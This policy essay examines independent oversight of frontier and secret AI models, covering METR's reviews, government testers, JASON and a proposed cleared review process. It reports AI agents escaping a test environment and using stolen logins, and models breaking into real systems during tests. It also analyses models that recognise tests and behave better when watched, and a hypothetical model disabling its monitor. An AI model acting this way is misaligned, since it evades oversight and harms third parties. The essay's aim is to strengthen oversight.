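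METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

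Readers would need METR's other evidence to choose between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, particularly for people who worry that AI is already advancing too fast, but it is also convenient for the company, because almost anything that explains why its research is going well would help its competitors.

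METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than two pages of blacked-out text, since readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they still have to rely on METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

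The same access led METR to disagree with part of the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider can judge whether a model has crossed that threshold, but Anthropic sets it and had revised it since its previous report.

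Preparing for an outside review can help a developer find its own mistakes. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

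### The dispute over METR's independence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading AI company should host evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The comparison with banks fails on this point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access, much as the Pentagon could let JASON's contract lapse.

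Gyges also argued that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that accountants with such ties to a company's staff might have to withdraw from auditing it.

Anthropic's test is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial requirements and still share the outlook of the people it reviews, as JASON's founders shared the outlook of officials they had known since the war. Operational independence is harder for a team that uses the company's offices, computers and internal tools. But METR's criticisms of the risk reports are evidence that it has not held back out of friendship, and people who know nobody in the industry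 may also know too little to review its work.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objected on different grounds. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly verify or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and Cotra argued that safety standards cannot develop if the public has to accept that judgement without seeing the evidence. METR's most heavily redacted study has this weakness, even if METR's judgement was sound.

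### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to explain things. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

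By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals a week later, saying an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company as describing a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

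The three researchers disagreed. ABC News reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

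Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden, and Balesni's precautions suggest he knew there were limits. But OpenAI did not say publicly what the three shared or how it caused harm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the breach was serious or a pretext.

The dismissals could weaken outside review whichever account is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about them had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. An employee who has watched this happen may answer an evaluator's questions correctly but volunteer nothing. The evaluator would then have the promised access but learn much less from it. Anthropic's staff presumably read about the dismissals during the last weeks of METR's interviews there.

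### A quick panel of cryptographers

Judging what an unreleased model has produced can be much easier than judging the model itself. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group examined the papers in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption.

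The panel's assessment also carries a November date, so its members either saw the results before the public did or worked extremely fast.

The new attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. For example, if the work grows as n raised to the power log₂ n, a problem of size 1,024 takes 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for the exponential. A machine doing a trillion steps a second would still need about 40 billion years to complete the 2¹⁰⁰ steps. These are not the running times of Anthropic's attack, but they show how a result can alarm mathematicians and still leave working systems safe for now. Someone has to work out whether the attack threatens those systems, and specialists can do that quickly.

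The panel had two advantages that METR lacked. A computer had already checked the proofs, so the panel could concentrate on what the results meant for encryption in use. Anthropic also published the papers, so any cryptographer can challenge the panel's verdict. Nobody could do this with the 1993 review of Skipjack until the cipher became public five years later. NIST, which issues the two standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

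The panel's verdict applies only to the published findings, so it doesn't help determine what else the internal model can do or whether Anthropic should keep using it.

### The American and British institutes

The US and British governments have their own testers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, and said at the time that the institute would not be a regulator.

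Both institutes therefore began with access that companies had agreed to give, and had no legal power to demand a model. A company that dislikes an institute's questions can give it less time or a weaker version. The company may hesitate to do so because the same government can regulate it or buy its products, but that pressure is not a duty to cooperate. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, is also a pledge. Its signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

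Voluntary access can still be extensive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

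The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. It published a report on the incident on 4 August, although the report reflected badly on both its own precautions and Anthropic's model. Customers of the general-release models could not have run this test, because they cannot turn the safeguards off. But a reviewer who can turn them off needs laboratory precautions at least as good as the developer's, or the review becomes a hazard too.

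Testing before release also misses any model that a company never intends to release. The 2024 American agreements, as announced, tied access to a public release. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so an agreement worded that way might never apply to it. METR reviewed the risk from Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to include it in its report.

### Who can see classified AI work

METR gets its access from companies, which cannot admit anyone to a classified government programme. The American institute's task in 2025 was to lead unclassified evaluations. Its staff and those of its British counterpart are government employees, so neither body supplies reviewers from outside government as JASON does.

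Some people without a government or company post could see classified AI work. An agency with a secret AI system could order a study of it from JASON, as other agencies have done for warheads and satellites. JASON's unclassified 2017 report for the Pentagon on artificial intelligence research surveyed the field rather than examining a secret system. If JASON has examined one since, the report may well be classified.

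The Pentagon's Project Meridian panel also brings in outsiders, but mostly from industry and only for one short study. No public arrangement gives independent scientists the continuing job of checking classified AI systems, and JASON can check them only when an agency asks.

### Evaluators whom a company could not refuse

Congress is considering whether to require companies to grant access. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would give a regulator more power than METR has, but the power would apply at release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

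The SAFE AI Act would deal with this more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Their role would be roughly that of the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, because they would answer to the government and the company could not simply disinvite them. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a financial reason to listen to evaluators' warnings.

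Government evaluators would be independent of the company but not of the officials who employ them, and the government might want the company's most dangerous system for its own use. METR could still be useful alongside them, since it can publish its disagreements with both the company and the government.

As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

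## What a cleared review of a secret AI project would need

JASON's methods suit problems that a small group of scientists can solve in a summer from basic physics and secret briefings. But a review of a secret AI model would need closer access than JASON usually gets and would have to be much faster.

### How a model differs from a missile

JASON could use physics to settle some questions with very little data. It could rule out gravitational-wave weapons with a textbook formula, and anyone who understands air resistance can work out roughly where a light decoy will separate from a warhead. No comparable theory predicts what an AI model will do. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and nobody can determine it by inspecting them.

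JASON explained this problem in an unclassified study for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In one of its examples, a network recognised a picture of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers then added a faint, noise-like pattern. The picture still looked like the same panda to people, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON wrote that nobody could know how such a network would respond to all possible inputs.

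Reviewers therefore have to measure what a model does, and rare failures take many trials to find. If a model fails in a share p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does serious damage in fewer than one task in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 trials with no such damage.

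Reviewers can test an AI model many times quickly because they can run many identical copies at once. If each trial takes ten minutes, 100 copies can finish 30,000 trials in 50 hours. By contrast, the Missile Defense Agency made only four attempts to intercept a target with its ground-based system between JASON's 2010 study and the end of 2018. But the reviewers would need the model itself and a lot of computing power, whereas JASON works mostly from briefings and documents.

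The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Unlike a warhead, a model might perform better because an inspector is watching. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and that current evaluation methods are not robust to this. It concludes that measured performance can show that further investigation is needed but cannot be definitive.

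Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model does serious damage in one task in 1,000, but recognises 95 per cent of tests as tests and does no damage in those. It would then do serious damage in only one test in 20,000. Reviewers who ran 30,000 tests would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing no damage at all. If they saw none, they would conclude that the model was at least ten times safer than it is. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the damage.

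Reviewers can partly get round this by reading records of the model's real work and examining how its developers trained it. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, would have government teams examine how leading AI companies train their models, looking for hidden behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it. The pilot alone would cost $250 million, about as much as 35 years of JASON studies at the 2019 rate.

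AI models also change faster than JASON works. In January, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), set a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. JASON's 2011 summer study of solar storms was not finished until November. If a study of an AI model took that long, the Pentagon could replace the model several times before the report arrived. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer makes sense for models that do many tasks and change constantly.

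### JASON's record on AI

The 2017 study also lets the public judge how well JASON understands AI. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked JASON four questions, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any task a person might. The questions included whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that AGI would need, and whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what people wanted.

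JASON was right about verification. It judged deep learning, the method behind most recent advances in AI, weak on reliability, accountability and resistance to attack, and thought these weaknesses might be hard to fix. It advised the Pentagon to test AI systems beyond the conditions in which it expected to use them. It also saw that only large organisations with huge data sets and many processors could do the most advanced research.

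JASON was much less successful on general AI. It said that the necessary breakthroughs had not happened and that progress was still limited to particular fields. It expected deep learning to affect AGI "only modestly" and recommended that the Pentagon keep its spending on AGI research modest. It also wrote that most computer scientists considered claims that AI posed an existential threat "at best uninformed".

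Nine years later, deep learning has produced far more general systems than JASON expected. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the US military used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. In November another Claude model found a new attack on lattice cryptography. People still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but the companies that build it now publish reports on whether their models could cause a catastrophe, so worrying about it no longer suggests that someone is uninformed.

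In fairness, JASON was describing the field as it stood in 2016, and a panel of prominent AI researchers had just reached a similar view. JASON also thought deep learning might one day be able to discuss what people in a picture were likely to do next, if someone collected enough data on human behaviour. It described how to train a network by having it predict the next word of a sentence. Today's language models begin their training this way, but JASON treated it as a minor technique and gave it one paragraph.

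The choice of briefers may have contributed to the mistake. An official in the sponsor's office arranged the briefings, held over three days in June and July 2016. Of the 17 briefers, nine came from universities and seven from government. Only one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company, although JASON wrote that the most advanced research was moving to large organisations.

The study does not show whether JASON could review a secret model, because it covered only unclassified basic research and JASON received no briefings on the Pentagon's own AI programmes. JASON's members were better at analysing how existing systems fail than at predicting what later ones would do, and a review before deployment depends more on analysing failures. But reviewers would still need recent experience with the largest models to know what to look for.

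### Experts without a stake

Most people with that experience work for the developers or own shares in them, and independent experts may know too little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. It advises against treating a long list of machine learning publications as proof that someone can assess the risks of the most advanced models. If the government brought AI development into one national project, the project might also recruit many of the experts needed to review it.

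One way to limit conflicts of interest is a waiting period. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes confidential review of safety research submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It would exclude academic reviewers who had received funding from a leading AI company in the previous 24 months. Reviewers could also come from an evaluation organisation such as METR, provided that no single developer supplied most of its funding. The second rule is lenient, because an organisation that got 49 per cent of its income from one company would qualify even though it could hardly afford to lose that income.

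For a secret government project, the ban should also cover shares and include the project's contractors. This would keep many of the best-informed people from writing the report, but the reviewers could still question them. Skipjack's designer helped the cipher's reviewers in this way, though more closely than a wary panel might have allowed.

### Published designs

Proposals for overseeing AI tend to borrow from nuclear regulators or build on existing government testers rather than copy JASON. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to the problem of secret AI, because she plans for a single AGI project under direct government control. She proposes a civilian board of technical experts that could stop the project. Staff would have to give it a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe for a particular use. The board would vote on the safety case before training,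 before internal use, and before the model received new permissions.

This board would have far more power than JASON. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts it with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear energy and took advice from four physicists who were not full members. She prefers the example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must give that board access and answer its recommendations but does not have to accept them, whereas her AGI board could refuse permission outright.

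Other proposals would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing body. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, wants a larger version that can make sustained, independent assessments. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), wants CAISI to have at least a technical advisory role in reviews until Congress creates a dedicated agency. A permanent centre could own its testing equipment and keep its staff all year, which JASON's professors cannot easily do. But its reviewers would be government employees, so they would be less independent when reviewing a secret government project than when testing a company's model.

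*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a much cheaper body that would ask developers three questions about who controls their AI and publish a judgement on whether the answers were satisfactory. It would not test models. A satisfactory answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a means of stopping the system that someone had used or independently tested, or an honest statement that nobody had. Cleared reviewers could privately ask a secret project's developers these questions, which outsiders could not ask in public.

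None of these designs has both self-selected members and access to classified systems, but parts of them could be combined. A hypothetical project helps show how.

### A model that repairs military networks

Suppose a defence agency has secretly adapted a commercial model to protect its computer networks. The model suggests repairs, and a person approves each one. The agency wants to let the model change software without approval, starting in 30 days. A bad repair could shut down a network that troops depend on, and a model that had learned to avoid supervision could turn off the software that monitors it.

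Congress should require the agency to tell the review group's chair and the responsible congressional committees about the project before the model is allowed to act without approval, because outsiders cannot review a project they don't know exists. The group would already have to exist, and its members would need to hold clearances, because 30 days is too short to recruit people and complete their background investigations.

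The group's members should choose one another, as JASON's do. *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), about one of JASON's founders, describes independence as part of the founders' original vision and a later source of friction with sponsors. JASON could refuse the three members DARPA tried to add in 2002 because it controlled its own membership. But self-selection also helped make JASON slow to admit women. Publishing members' names and financial interests, and limiting how long they serve, would make an insular membership easier to notice and correct. Unlike the Skipjack panel, the group should also include at least one known critic of the kind of system under review.

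The government could still block a member by refusing a clearance. No outside body could easily overturn the refusal, but Congress could require the agency to explain it in writing to the committees. That would not have saved Oppenheimer's clearance, but it might discourage an agency from rejecting people merely for criticising it.

Congress should write the main question into law. It might ask what serious harm the model could do with its new permissions, and how well the safeguards would limit that harm. This resembles the 2010 request for the "capabilities and limitations" of missile defence and, unlike Team B's mandate, doesn't favour one answer. The agency and the reviewers could add their own questions. If anyone narrowed a question, the report should include both versions so that Congress could see the change. Subrata Ghoshroy, the former GAO analyst, said that GAO had replaced Berman's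 question about falsified data with an easier one, and readers of the published report could not have known.

Officials would still decide whether the agency should use such a model at all. The reviewers could report how often it broke a network in tests, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the country should accept for a faster defence.

### Thirty days of testing

For the first week the reviewers would use the model through its ordinary interface without knowing how its safeguards work. Matt Blaze was in roughly that position when he found the flaw in Clipper. For the next two weeks they would have full access to the model, its training records, the logs of its past repairs and the staff who built it. The missile agency's Red Team followed the same sequence before it became the Black Team. The last nine days would be for writing the report and checking it for secrets.

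The reviewers would need to choose their own samples from the raw logs, unlike the team that examined TRW's software, which relied on data the companies had already processed. They would also need to test the exact version of the model that the agency planned to deploy, with the same permissions, on an offline copy of a military network. In 2026 the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations partly because the institute had left the model connected to the internet.

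The equipment for such tests may eventually exist. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told officials to plan an AI test range for national security work, if Congress provides the money. It also ordered them to start creating a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The reserve could supply some cleared specialists, but it is meant to help federal agencies when they need it, so its members would not automatically be free to criticise those agencies.

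Ten reviewers working full-time for 30 days would spend about ten person-months, more than twice the average for a JASON report in 2019. Few professors could leave their other work for a month whenever an agency finished a model, so the group would need some permanent staff to prepare tests and repeat them when the model changed. Permanent staff may come to depend on the work, as Lincoln Laboratory's did, so the part-time members should have the final say over the report.

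Security officials would object that every extra person is another possible leak. Ten more people add little risk if hundreds already work on the project, but a report that collects the model's worst failures would be especially valuable to a spy. The NeurIPS proposal sensibly requires reviewers to work in a secure environment and keep no copies. The agency should apply the same rule and should not use secrecy as a reason to withhold the model.

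A harder objection is that review causes delay. The Pentagon's January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for robust oversight of a national project, but warns that Chinese laboratories are serious competitors and that the race has already begun. If an enemy were attacking the networks now, waiting 30 days for a report could do more harm than a few bad repairs.

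In that case the head of the agency could sign an order to deploy the model early on a small number of networks while the review continued. For ordinary projects, the review could run alongside staff training and other preparations, so it need not add 30 days. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, President Trump's order of June 2026 calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. An agency that considers this reasonable for companies would find it awkward to argue that 30 days is too long for a review of its own model.

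Skipping the review may not save time either. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then avoid using it. They also worry that confident, precise recommendations will make operators trust a model too much. Which problem a particular unit will have is hard to predict, but knowing how often the model makes mistakes would help with both.

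When the agency updated the model, the permanent staff could repeat the 30,000 trials in a little over two days. A new full review would be needed only when the agency substantially retrained the model or gave it new permissions. Requiring a full review for every small update would either stop the updates or turn the reviews into a formality.

### The report and who pays for it

The reviewers should send the full report to the agency and the congressional committees on the same day, which makes it harder for any one recipient to suppress it. The public waited decades for the CIA-sponsored panel's report on the 1979 flash.

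The head of the agency would then have to answer each serious finding in writing before the model could act on its own. The head could reject a finding, as the energy secretary can reject advice from the nuclear safety board. But the answer would have to name the official who accepted the risk and include two items borrowed from *Who Can Say No?*: who could stop the model and when somebody had last tried.

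An unclassified summary should appear within 60 days. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the law already gives the defence secretary 60 days to publish the Pentagon inspector general's regular reports after sending them to Congress, leaving out anything that would threaten national security. Without such a deadline, the government took six years to release JASON's 2010 summary on missile defence. The reviewers would write the summary, and officials could remove only classified material. The reviewers would also list the kinds of evidence removed, as METR did for its study at Anthropic.

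Some projects are so secret that even a careful summary would reveal too much. For those, the group could publish one annual statement of how many reviews it had done and how many had ended with an agency rejecting a serious finding. The public would learn very little about any single project, but it would know if agencies were routinely rejecting such findings.

Publishing a summary risks false reassurance. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that a White House plan to examine new models before release would not solve the safety problem. People can easily keep relying on an approval after the version it covered has been replaced. Officials may also drop the caveats, as Cheney did when he wrote that JASON had found no "showstoppers" in Brilliant Pebbles. Reviewers should therefore never call a model "safe" in the summary. They could write that they saw no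 serious damage in 30,000 trials, that the model appeared to recognise some of the trials as tests, and that nobody had tested it during a real attack. They should also be free to correct officials who misquote them.

The agency that runs the project should not pay for the review or be able to cancel it. JASON nearly closed in 2019 because one Pentagon office let a contract lapse. Congress could fund the review group for several years at a time, through a body that runs no AI projects. Most of the group's costs would be for staff, secure rooms and computing power, so it could not survive a year with few reviews if it were paid only by the review.

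A statute also has to require the review. The Pentagon's January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and testing requirements are among its targets. The board could therefore waive reviews required only by department policy. It belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office tried to drop JASON in 2019. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, that under secretary has also overseen the Pentagon's main AI office since August 2025. The same official is thus responsible for speeding up AI and for some of the processes that might slow it down.

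### Would inspectors or regulators do better?

The same GAO report is evidence that existing watchdogs can criticise military AI without a new group. GAO found that the AI office had staffing and cooperation problems in carrying out the department's rules on responsible AI. The office responsible for overseeing those rules had filled only three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials also told GAO that AI projects, including some weapons, don't always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

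GAO published these findings even though the Pentagon probably did not welcome them. Unlike JASON, inspectors general can also demand records and protect staff who report problems. But auditors can count vacant posts much more easily than they can find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. GAO lacked the technical means to settle the argument over TRW's software. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the same weakness in a review of advanced AI, and suggests a special inspector general with technical staff.

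A special inspector general would be a good partner for the reviewers, because the inspector could force an agency to hand over missing logs and the reviewers could interpret them. But the president can remove inspectors general, so relying on them alone would be unwise.

A stronger objection, from supporters of binding regulation, is that an agency determined to deploy a dangerous model can read the advice and deploy it anyway. In 1966 JASON told McNamara that bombing North Vietnam was not working, but it had no power to stop the bombing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory, independent safety evaluation of any model before a company releases it. The proposal covers public releases, so it would miss the network model, but the argument for it applies at least as well to secret systems.

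However, Congress probably could not give a veto to a group that chooses its own members. Under the Constitution, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint anyone who holds significant government power. A group that gained a veto would therefore lose the control over its membership that let JASON refuse DARPA's candidates. A president who wanted to deploy the model could then appoint reviewers who agreed, instead of having to dispute the group's findings.

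Congress could instead give the veto to a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes and the testing to the self-selected group, which would send its findings to both the board and Congress. If a president filled the board with allies, it might approve the network model despite a bad report. But the committees would already have the report and could withhold the project's money.
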